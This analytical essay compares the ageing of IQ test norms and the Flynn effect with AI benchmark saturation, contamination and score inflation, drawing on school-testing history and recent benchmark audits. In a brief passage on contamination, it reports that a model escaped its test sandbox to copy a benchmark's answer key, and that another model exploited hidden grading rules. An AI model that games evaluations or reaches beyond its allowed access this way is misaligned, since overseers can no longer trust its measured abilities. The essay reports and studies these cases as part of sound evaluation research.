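Examiners' marking standards can also change. On Raven's matrices an answer is right or wrong, but on Similarities and Vocabulary the examiner must decide whether an answer deserves full marks, partial marks or none. Examiners who had read about rising scores might, without meaning to, start marking doubtful answers more severely. Average scores would then fall even if the people and the questions had not changed.

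The clearest evidence that examiners' marking drifts comes from medical schools, where students move between stations and an examiner marks each performance. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* describes a test in which examiners marked video recordings of the same performances at different points in an exam. The recordings scored 1.3 points (6.2%) lower when shown late than when shown early. The ordinary exam results had shown no significant trend, so detecting the drift required holding the performances constant.

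The difference was 0.35 standard deviations, equivalent to about 5 points on an IQ scale. But it arose within a single exam, so it is weak evidence of how marking changes over decades. One could run a similar experiment on old intelligence tests by giving today's examiners a mixture of old and new answers with the dates removed. Drift in marking can't explain the gains of the Dutch conscripts, because marking their test required no judgment.

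### Gains that passed the check

Scores sometimes rise even on subscales that pass an invariance check. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) compared two representative samples of German speakers, 1,267 people in all, on six subscales that had passed such a check. Between 2005 and 2024, scores rose on all six, by 0.18 to 1.24 standard deviations, or roughly 3 to 19 IQ points. People with low scores gained most.

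Declines in scores can also pass an invariance test. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports a drop of about 5 IQ points a decade in reasoning with figures, based on 19,474 secondary school pupils. These pupils were all of similar age and took only one kind of test, and smartphones became ubiquitous during the same years, so the result may not extend to adults or to other abilities. It is also hard to reconcile with the gains in the other study. Invariance means that the questions worked the same way in both years, but it doesn't correct for differences between the samples.

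The gains on the six subscales don't contradict Wicherts and colleagues as directly as they seem to. A subscale can measure the same narrow ability as before while its relation to other abilities changes, which is what the 2024 study found. The "positive manifold" in its title is the set of positive correlations from which psychologists infer g. Between 2005 and 2024 those correlations weakened, and the share of the variation in scores that a single factor could account for fell by 4 to 7 percentage points. The suggested reason is specialisation. If people increasingly develop the particular skills that their education and work reward, skill in one area becomes a weaker predictor of skill in another. A single IQ score then describes a person less well than it used to, even if every skill has improved.

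If the weakest test takers gain most, people become more alike in ability, and that alone lowers the correlations between subtests. For example, two subtests with loadings of 0.8 correlate at 0.64. If the variance of ability shrinks by a fifth and nothing else changes, the correlation falls to about 0.59. The 2024 study found its largest gains among low scorers, so this may explain some of the weakening in its correlations. *To g or Not to g?* also warns against inferring a change in average g from correlations, because they depend on loadings and error too.

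The weakening itself is not well established. Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, studied 1,392 Austrians tested between 2005 and 2018. Scores rose in every domain, but the measure of how closely the subtests are related fell only from 0.908 to 0.892, which could be chance. The two studies share three authors and a starting year, so they are hardly independent. Andrzejewski, Fries and Pietschnig (2026), in *Executive Function Flynn Effects Are Independent of Psychometric g*, report that correlations between tests grew somewhat stronger among older Europeans from 2005 to 2022 while scores rose.

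*Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect* covers more than 3,000 changes in test scores between 1909 and 2025, the largest collection so far. The changes ranged from a loss of 0.11 IQ points a year to a gain of 0.30, depending on the narrow ability. Many of the tests were not invariant enough to determine how much of this was a change in the ability itself.

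## How far does benchmark saturation resemble the ageing of test norms?

A test with outdated norms still ranks people in the right order, but a saturated benchmark no longer ranks the best models. In that respect, saturation is more like the low ceiling of the Dutch army's matrices test in 1982 than the test's thirty-year-old norms. How common saturation is depends on what one counts, and the best measurement so far, by Akhtar and colleagues, is quite sensitive to how they set up the calculation.

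### How Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation

They studied 60 benchmarks made up of text questions or tasks, most of which appear regularly in the reports that large developers publish with new models. For each benchmark they took the five best scores from a public leaderboard and asked how far apart the first and fifth were, compared with the luck involved in any test score. If s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, written as fractions, and n is the number of questions, the index S is

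SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, which is roughly how large a gap luck alone would produce. R is the actual gap divided by SE. If the first and fifth models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 15 had high saturation and 14 very high, which gives the total of 29.

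The formula has √n where an ordinary standard error would have n. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root so that the size of a test would not affect the result too strongly.

Suppose that a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model gets 95% right and the fifth-best gets 90%. The square root of 400 is 20, so

SE = √((0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 20) = 0.083

R = 0.05 / 0.083 = 0.60

S = exp(−0.36) = 0.70

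To three decimal places, S is 0.695, just below the threshold for high saturation. With 400 in place of 20, the standard error is only 0.0185. The gap of 5 points, or 20 questions, is then 2.7 standard errors, which most researchers would accept as a real difference, and S drops to 0.0007. The same two scores are therefore nearly tied or clearly different, depending on which number is used.

The discrepancy grows with the number of questions. For a benchmark of 10,000 questions, the formula gives the same margin of error that the ordinary calculation gives for 100. A benchmark of 1,000 questions can be rated as highly saturated even when the first and fifth models are 3.4 ordinary standard errors apart.

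There is a decent argument for a wider margin, because the ordinary standard error covers only chance in which questions are on the test. Leaderboard scores also vary with prompt wording, software settings and who ran the test. But it doesn't follow that the right correction is a square root.

Akhtar and colleagues publish the details for five benchmarks, which makes it possible to redo the calculation with the ordinary standard error:

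| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth | S as published | S with ordinary standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
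| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Three of the five benchmarks count as highly saturated in the published version and only one in the other. But the right-hand column isn't correct either. The five best models on MATH-500 score between 98.2% and 99.2%, so it should count as saturated. Its first and fifth models are 1.4 ordinary standard errors apart, too close to separate, but its S of 0.14 falls in the bin for "low" saturation. Anyone who changed the standard error would also have to redraw the bins.

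The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated therefore depends on one reasonable convention for measuring saturation. It also applies only to well-known benchmarks, since the study left out those that developers rarely report. Other researchers have started to use the convention. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the index to seven writing benchmarks too, where it fits less well because the formula assumes that each answer is either right or wrong.

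### Saturated or only stuck?

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically alike and the best score is close to the ceiling. Their formula measures only whether the models are alike. It uses the best score any model has achieved so far in place of the ceiling.

Using 100% as the ceiling would also be a mistake, because answer keys contain errors. If 6% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores about 94%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, gives rates of invalid questions from 2% on one set of mathematics questions to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. (The chart behind these figures plots a measure that normally means the share of bad questions among the 50 most suspicious ones, so the rate for GSM8K as a whole is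 probably much lower.)

But if the best score is the ceiling, the best model is always at the ceiling, whatever it scored. The index therefore doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation, where the leading models are tied well below the maximum score. LiveBench has the highest S of the five, yet the best models score only about 79% on it. Akhtar and colleagues themselves say this looks like stagnation. The figure of 29 is best read as the number of benchmarks on which the leading models have similar scores, whether from saturation or stagnation.

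Stagnant scores can start rising again without any change to the test. In slides for a conference talk, Akhtar and colleagues cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as a benchmark on which models were stuck until a new kind of model appeared. Scores at a benchmark's true ceiling won't rise in this way. If five people all scored 30 out of 60 on a human test, the natural conclusion would be that they were about equally able or that the test was too short to separate them, not that it was outdated.

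### Which benchmarks saturate?

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Of those released in the previous two years, 43% had high or very high saturation, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. On its own this trend was not statistically significant, but age and test size had the most consistent effects when Akhtar and colleagues put all the properties into one regression. Citations didn't matter once they had allowed for age.

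Larger tests were less saturated, but this partly follows from how the index S is calculated. For the same scores of 95% and 90%, S is 0.83 with 100 questions, 0.70 with 400 and 0.48 with 1,600. The effect is real, since longer tests separate models better, but some effect of size would have appeared even if benchmarks of all sizes had identical leaderboards.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Crowdsourced benchmarks also tend to be older, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the experts.

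Keeping the test questions private seemed to make no difference to saturation, which surprised people who blame it on leaks. This finding is weak, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If privacy halved the risk of saturation, from about 50% to 25%, one of the four would be saturated on average instead of two, and chance could easily hide that difference. The comparison of answer formats is more convincing. The 28 benchmarks with fixed answer choices and the 31 with free answers were similar in age and about equally saturated. English-only benchmarks looked more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average.

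### Where the comparison with IQ norms holds

In both cases the test stays the same while average scores rise, because higher-scoring test-takers replace earlier ones. The Dutch recruits of 1982 scored 20 points higher on matrices than those of 1952, but they were different men, born later. Similarly, a released model's score stays roughly the same, and the average rises because developers release new models.

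An outdated comparison group also makes new test-takers look unusually good. When GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, came out in 2023, the best model got 39% on a selected set of the questions. In the data that Akhtar and colleagues collected, a model with 83% ranked only fifth. A developer who compares a new model with the original results can make a fairly ordinary one look exceptional, just as the Dutch recruits of 1982 would have scored misleadingly well against the norms of 1952. The remedy is the same as for intelligence tests, which is to state when the comparison group was tested and replace it with a current one.

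A new comparison group does not remove a test's ceiling. Flynn avoided the ceiling of the Dutch test by using the median, which worked because he wanted to know about the typical recruit. People who follow AI mostly want to know about the best model, and the best models are the ones at the ceiling. A median over all models would avoid the ceiling, but it would describe the typical model instead of the best one.

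### Months and decades

The meta-analysis *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) finds that robot benchmarks that were hard when released were saturated 7 to 21 months later.

The tasks for one robot in the SimplerEnv simulator lasted 7 months before models saturated them, and those for another robot lasted 21. On the day the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark came out, an existing model had already saturated one version of it.

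These times depend on a loose definition, under which a benchmark is saturated once the best system has at least an even chance on 90% of the tasks. The item response formula implies that a task is most informative about a system that has an even chance on it, so a benchmark could meet this definition and still work well.

Benchmarks saturate at different speeds. Stanford HAI writes that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months, and reports that the best models gained 30 points on Humanity's Last Exam in one year. GPQA lasted more than two years before Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called it "clearly saturated". ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs released in 2009, took over a decade to saturate. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), the best score was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 points the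 next year.

Even so, the difference in speed changes what testers can do. Pearson published the WAIS-5 about 18 months after it began testing people for the norms. In that time the average American gained perhaps half an IQ point, so the norms were still current. Several of the robot benchmarks were saturated in less than 18 months.

Regular revision is still a good habit, but a benchmark's age is a poor guide to when it needs revising. The error in an old IQ norm grows fairly steadily with age, which is why courts can subtract a fixed amount for each year. Benchmarks do not become saturated at a similarly steady rate. Akhtar and colleagues found that 43% of the benchmarks under two years old in their study were already saturated, while 45% of those over five years old were not. Benchmark makers therefore have to watch the gaps between the leading models, and Akhtar and colleagues recommend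 that they decide in advance what result will make them revise or retire a benchmark.

### A norm sample of models

A norm sample works because it represents a population that exists whether or not anyone tests it. Pearson could match its 2,020 adults to the census, but there is no equivalent for AI models. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) asks whether two models with the same design and training data belong to one population, and which population a retrained version of an old model belongs to. It concludes that scores based on a reference group don't suit AI unless a stable population emerges.

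A model's score on an IQ-style scale can depend heavily on which models are in the reference group. If ten models average 70% on a benchmark, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model that scores 85% gets 100 + 15 × 1.5, or about 122. If a developer then releases ten near-copies of a model that scores 90%, and they join the reference group, the group's average rises to 80% and its standard deviation to about 12 points. The IQ-style score of the model with 85% falls to 106, although neither it nor the original ten models have changed.

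One substitute is to score models against a single reference model. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) does this with Gemini 1.5 Flash and proposes repeating it periodically with newer reference models. This gives a dated point of comparison, but a single model has no spread of ability, so it can't show whether a lead of 5 points is large or small. The paper also predicts that its tests will miss improvements in future models because scores are already levelling off, and a new reference model won't fix that.

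The Arena leaderboard rates models by having people vote between two models' answers, so it needs no norm sample. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 the top four companies' best models were within 25 rating points of each other. By the usual rating formula, the strongest of the four would win about 54% of its votes against the weakest. An Arena rating, like an IQ, gives a standing within a group and doesn't show what a model can do.

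*Evaluating AI Evaluation* prefers fixed standards, like those of a driving test. These don't go out of date when other models improve, but someone has to know how much ability is enough for the purpose, which is much harder than finding an average.

The lack of a natural population also affects correlations between tests. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people do on mental tests. But Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds that the dominant factor behind this pattern among models appears to be a proxy for size (the number of adjustable values in a model), which has no counterpart in human populations.

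Flynn's point about sprinting and the high jump applies even more strongly to AI models. Two abilities can correlate across every model released so far because both improve with model size, then stop correlating as soon as a developer changes the training. So when one benchmark saturates, a second that used to correlate with it is not a safe replacement.

### Training and human baselines

Dutch boys were not raised to do well on the army's 40 matrices, and most of them saw the test only once. AI developers can check how their models score on a public benchmark and adjust the training until the scores improve, even without using the test questions themselves. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) notes that coaching and exposed questions are old problems in human testing, which AI makes worse. The size of the effect in people is roughly known, since children who retake an IQ test gain 5 or 6 points.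 Models have no similar general figure, because the gain depends on how hard the developer tries.

Flynn's demand for evidence from outside the test still applies to benchmarks. When IQ scores rose, he looked for matching gains in school results and daily life and did not find them. Researchers should check a rise in benchmark scores in the same way.

Human baselines differ from test norms because the models being tested are not part of the group that sets the baseline. If a benchmark's makers measured human performance properly in 2024, their baseline will still be nearly right in 2026, however much models have improved, because people's average scores change by a few IQ points a decade at most. Testing a new sample of people would achieve little unless the old sample was badly chosen.

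A human baseline can be accurate and still stop being useful. Stanford HAI's yearly survey expresses the best model's score as a percentage of the human score, so 105% means 5% better than people. Its 2023 article gives a human baseline of about 80% for a test of questions about images and a best model score of 84.3%, or 105% of the baseline. A perfect model would reach 125% on that test but only 105% on one where people get 95% right, so the same figure can mean a modest lead on one benchmark and a perfect score on another.

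It is also unclear what a human-level score shows about a model. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) criticises researchers for applying human norms to models, because this assumes that the test measures the same thing in both. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* points out, for example, that computer programs have outscored most people on Raven's matrices since the 1990s, with a lot of help from the programmers, who translated the patterns into a form the programs could use. People who score high on Raven's usually reason well in general, but those programs could do little except solve matrices.

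## Are rising benchmark scores real gains in ability?

A developer who trains a model with a benchmark in mind can raise the model's score more than its ability. The dispute over IQ gains is little help in estimating the size of this effect, because nobody trained the Dutch recruits for their test. American school testing in the 1980s is a closer comparison, because teachers knew which test was coming and the public judged schools by the results.

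### Every state above average

American elementary schools used commercial achievement tests to compare their pupils with the rest of the country. These tests have norms, as IQ tests do, so about half of all pupils should score above the national average. John Jacob Cannell, president of a West Virginia citizens' group, surveyed the results and found nearly every state above it. In the subtitle of his report, *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools*, Cannell (1987) claimed that all fifty were. That claim is less certain than it sounds because only 32 states tested pupils statewide (Education Week, 1987). For the other 18, Cannell had averages from selected districts.

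According to Education Week (1988), the publishers replied that pupils had improved since the norms were set. If so, the norms were out of date and the children really did know more. The other possibility was score inflation, a rise in scores larger than the rise in the ability the test is meant to measure. Testing a new norm sample can't show which explanation is right, because it brings the average back to the 50th percentile in either case.

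An independent test of the same content, for which nobody has prepared, can show whether rising scores reflect real gains in ability. If pupils know more mathematics, they should do better on both the familiar test and the independent one, but if they have only learned to handle the familiar test, the gain should largely disappear on the other. The National Assessment of Educational Progress can serve as such a check. In a 1990 follow-up to Cannell's survey, Linn, Graue and Sanders found that National Assessment results did not fully support the gains states had reported.

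### What happened on an unfamiliar test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, used a check test in a large, poor, unnamed city district. The district had used a multiple-choice test, which they call Test C, until 1986, when it switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools, whose teachers had by then spent four years with Test B.

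The district reported scores as grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 means the seventh month of third grade, which was the national average at the time of year when the district tested. These are the mathematics scores of the median school:

| Year | Test | Grade equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, in its last year as the district's test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
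| 1990 | Test C, given by the researchers | 3.83 (3.7 on newer norms) |

In mathematics, pupils in 1990 scored four months lower on Test C than pupils in 1986. They also scored six months lower on Test C than on Test B, once both tests had norms of about the same age. The district's own figures, seen alone, suggested instead that mathematics performance dipped in 1987 and then recovered.

Pupils who took Test B for the first time in 1987 and pupils who took Test C unprepared in 1990 both scored 3.7. Taken at face value, this means that the pupils' mathematics had not improved and that the whole recovery came from preparation for Test B. The two tests have different grade scales, so some of the recovery may have been real, but these scores show little sign of it.

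About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990. In mathematics the median pupil was at the 67th percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C. On a bell curve that is a difference of 0.41 standard deviations, or about 6 points on an IQ scale. The gap was 13 percentile points in vocabulary and only 4 in reading. Some schools had much larger gaps, including one that scored more than three years lower on Test C in mathematics.

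Perhaps the children just didn't try on a test that didn't count. To check, Koretz and colleagues gave a smaller group a second version of Test B, with different questions of the same kind. It didn't count either, and the median pupil was at the 78th percentile in mathematics on both versions. This result also makes it unlikely that teachers had mainly drilled the exact questions. (Practice on the first version may have hidden a small drop on the second.)

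So scores showed no inflation when checked against new questions in the old style, but a lot when checked against a different test of the same subject. A further test, which covered the content of Test B but included open-ended questions, confirmed this. Pupils scored 15 percentile points lower on it in mathematics and 7 in reading. Open-ended questions are harder for everyone, so the researchers had first adjusted the scoring with the help of pupils in two other districts.

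These were preliminary results from one grade in one district, and there is still disagreement over what causes score inflation. *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (Phelps, 2005) re-examines Cannell's data, finds no evidence that high stakes cause it, and attributes it to lax test security instead. Leaked questions don't seem to explain the results in the district Koretz and colleagues studied, given how well pupils did on the second version of Test B, but leaks may well have mattered elsewhere.

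### Altered tasks and fresh twins

AI models score considerably lower on familiar programming tasks after small changes to them. The MaxxBench benchmark takes 89 tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE, and alters what they ask for or the code they start from, for example by requiring lowercase file names. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dropped from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The drop is more striking because DeepSWE's tasks, according to Epoch AI, were written from scratch to keep them out of training data.

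Both models still solved more than 60% of the altered tasks, so most of what they could do carried over. The missing 13 to 16 points are not necessarily all inflation either, because the alterations may have made the tasks harder. Koretz and colleagues had their two other districts to deal with this problem. The equivalent for AI would be to run models that can't have seen the original tasks:

inflation ≈ (drop for models that may have seen the originals) − (drop for models that cannot have seen them)

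The two groups should start with similar scores, because the same increase in difficulty lowers a score of 50% by more points than a score of 95%.

Without such a control, a low score on a new test can mean very little. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 39% on SWE-Bench Pro, an older programming benchmark, and zero on DeepSWE, and suggests that mid-tier models had been overperforming on easier tests. But DeepSWE is harder, so a mediocre programmer who had never seen either benchmark might also score 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE.

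Earlier researchers wrote new questions that match an old benchmark as closely as possible. The best-known set is GSM1k, a 2024 counterpart to the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) reports a gap of up to 8% between some models' scores on the two. Also in 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in word problems or added irrelevant clauses. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) reports that models with high scores often failed the new versions.

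A newly written counterpart to an existing benchmark, such as GSM1k, resembles the second version of Test B. It can expose a model that has memorised the original questions, but a model that has learned only to solve problems of that style will pass.

A developer can cause this narrower kind of inflation without being dishonest. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that when everyone tries to improve on a popular benchmark, they end up keeping the methods that suit it. Teachers do much the same when they keep whatever raises the test score.

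### Questions in the training data

Researchers can sometimes get a model to write out benchmark questions it has memorised. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested this on four base models, which have been trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained further to work as chatbots. The researchers gave them questions from 20 benchmarks and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write the next questions in the same benchmark, in order and with the answers. It also reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from the programming benchmark HumanEval.

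Contamination is the presence of test questions in a model's training data. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if a model wrote out the whole question and its reference answer.

| Base model | HumanEval questions leaked | GSM8K questions leaked | Average score, 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
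| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last in the right-hand column. That column is a worst case because it counts every leaked question as one ERNIE could not solve. On GSM8K, this cuts its score by 74 points, from 91.2% to 17.2%. All 17.2 points come from the 19.9% of questions that did not count as leaked, so ERNIE got about 86% of those right, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. If it had got 86% of all the questions right, its score would have dropped by only about 5 points.

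The leak probably added more than five points to ERNIE's score, since ERNIE may also have learned from questions that it didn't write out. Recitation proves that a model has seen a test, but measuring how much that helped requires testing the model on new questions.

Contamination can improve scores a lot. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small models with known amounts of contamination. Including a single copy of the test set in the training data lowered their error below what the usual trends predict for an uncontaminated model with unlimited computing power. The largest model had 344 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, so the size of the effect may be different in larger models.

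Models can also learn a benchmark's hidden grading rules. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for AI agents, asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and doesn't mention vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the four ranges that the hidden checks use. A good musician might guess the usual choir ranges, so this example alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from an earlier report by Schaeffer and Räuker, which found that the model kept applying such hidden rules even after they had edited the task to contradict them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found signs of hidden rules in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

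In 2026, models also tried to get the answers during the evaluation itself. Kimi K3 got online and copied a benchmark's answer key, according to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026).

### Tests newer than the model

A model can't have memorised questions written after its cutoff, the date its training data ends. If its scores on older questions depend on memory, it should score lower on these later ones. *InteractBench* (2026) looked for such a drop by sorting programming problems by year, and found only gradual changes for all six models it examined. This is evidence against a single large leak of problems into the training data, but it doesn't rule out a gradual one, because older problems have had more time to spread online.

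A more sensitive comparison can change the conclusion. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) examines tests in which models forecast events that have already happened. It found that none of four leading models declined relative to other models on events just after its own cutoff. But one of the four, GPT-5.5, showed a significant drop when compared with forecasts that models in its own family had made before anyone knew the outcomes.

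A model may have trained on material newer than its stated cutoff. The cutoff usually applies to the first phase of training, and developers may add newer material later. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) warns that this could affect its own result. The agent used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose stated cutoff is January 2025, and the International Physics Olympiad set the exam that July. Google released the model in February 2026, seven months after the exam, so the exam could have entered its training data.

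*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) adds that several developers state no training cutoff, and that the latest models' cutoffs fall in mid-2026, which leaves only a few months of newer tasks to test them on. The safe rule is to use questions that were still unpublished when the model was released. Such a test is free of contamination only for models that already exist, so each new model needs new questions.

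### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified suffered from both contamination and bad marking, and each made the other worse. Its 500 tasks come from real changes to open-source software. A model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, which must then pass tests the model can't see. OpenAI put the benchmark together in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, when the best score was 80.9%. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the reasons for stopping.

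Engineers re-examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. In one, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task description. A programmer who solved every task except the faulty ones would score 84%, so real improvement could raise scores very little further.

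Models that had seen the solutions could still raise their scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter called `edit_only`. The hidden tests required this parameter, which would be hard to guess without having seen it before. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions word for word. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a finding that models given only the description can name the file that contains the bug in up to 76% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, compared with up to 53% on other software.

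OpenAI's conclusion that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement is convincing for the last few points. It doesn't follow that the first 75% also came from memorization, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how much of the total did.

Some tests were also too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) wrote stricter ones for about half of the tasks, and the five best agents lost 14.6 points on average. Marking errors therefore both lowered and raised scores, so nobody can correct an old score just by adding back the faulty tasks.

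OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. If 30% are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%, so at least 10 of the 80.3 points must have come from broken tasks, either because their tests accepted incomplete work or because the model met unstated requirements.

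### Does one general factor run through benchmark scores?

Scores on different benchmarks are closely related, which one might not expect if training towards one benchmark raised only that score. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports 82% for 83 models on tests of creativity. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and gives the usual figure for people as 40–60%.

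This factor is not necessarily g. As Krakauer points out, developers design each model to improve on the last, so later models are generally better at every skill. If two skills are unrelated among models released in the same month, but release date accounts for 80% of the variation in each, the two skills will correlate at 0.8 across all the models. A psychometrician would then find a strong general factor that reflected only release date.

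Release date and model size only partly explain the correlation between real models' scores. When Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from the scores, the factor still accounted for 77% of the variation. Kearns found that the average correlation between 19 reasoning tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after allowing for model size. The remaining correlation could reflect a general ability, or it could arise because developers train their models on overlapping texts.

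Even the number of factors depends on the method. In Kearns's data, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation with plain percentages. After a conversion that undoes the flattening of scores near the floor and ceiling, there were two large factors of nearly equal size.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found that a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark described the scores best. They also warned that many of the models are modified copies of a few base models, so 4,000 models provide much less information than 4,000 people would.

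Krakauer also reports that the factor explained 92% of the variation in 2023–24 but 64% once reasoning models arrived. The later figure comes from only four models, far too few to conclude that AI abilities are becoming less correlated.

The main problem in judging inflation is that contamination can produce a general factor by itself, because a developer whose training data contains one public test set probably has others in it too. ERNIE had the highest average of the four base models before the adjustment, so a general factor based on those scores would probably have ranked it highest. Measurement invariance between people and models isn't guaranteed either. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, use a personality questionnaire to show that a test calibrated on people can stop being valid when models answer it.

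A general factor in benchmark scores needs supporting evidence from outside the tests, such as the link with success at work that Jensen cited for g.

### Problems with no answer to memorise

Flynn argued in 1987 that IQ gains could not be gains in intelligence because the achievements that should have come with them were missing. The same argument doesn't work against AI, at least in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and released it in November 2026. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification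 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so the training data could not have contained the proof. Claude had read a great deal of mathematics, but so have human mathematicians, and using known methods to prove something new is what people normally mean by mathematical ability. The theory that rising mathematics scores reflect only test preparation can't explain this proof.

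The proof doesn't show how much of any particular benchmark score is real. A model that can prove a famous conjecture may still have seen the answers to GSM8K during training. In remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge also describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, so the result doesn't measure what Claude would have done alone. A famous success also comes without a count of the failures, so it can't be used to rank two models or measure progress from year to year. Finally, the proof is evidence about mathematics, where a computer can check the result. As with Flynn's sprinters and high jumpers, a gain there need not bring an equal gain in, say, laboratory work.

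New, checkable work like this is the best evidence that an ability exists, and an unfamiliar test is the best way to measure how much of a score reflects it. That test should cover the same skill in a different format, come out after the model does, and have its difficulty rated using test takers who had no chance to prepare for either version. A new set of questions in the old format is easier to make and will catch memorised answers, but it can miss other kinds of score inflation. The second version of Test B, for example, would have shown no problem with the secret district's scores.

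## Do harder questions solve the problem of a low ceiling?

Harder questions raise a test's ceiling, but they also make the test worse at measuring weaker test takers. Under the item response formula with a discrimination of 1, test takers of ability 2 and 4 get about 88 and 98 right on 100 questions of difficulty 0, a gap of 10. On 100 questions of difficulty 3, they get about 27 and 73 right, a gap of 46. But for two weaker test takers, of ability −2 and 0, the gap shrinks from 38 to 4, because both get nearly all the harder questions wrong.

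### Raven's matrices since 1938

The British psychologist John C. Raven published the standard version of his matrices in 1938, with 60 puzzles in five sets of 12. In the 1940s he added an advanced version for adolescents and adults of above-average ability. A test for the whole population can't devote many of its 60 puzzles to the top few percent, so there was a need for a harder version even though the standard one was not yet outdated.

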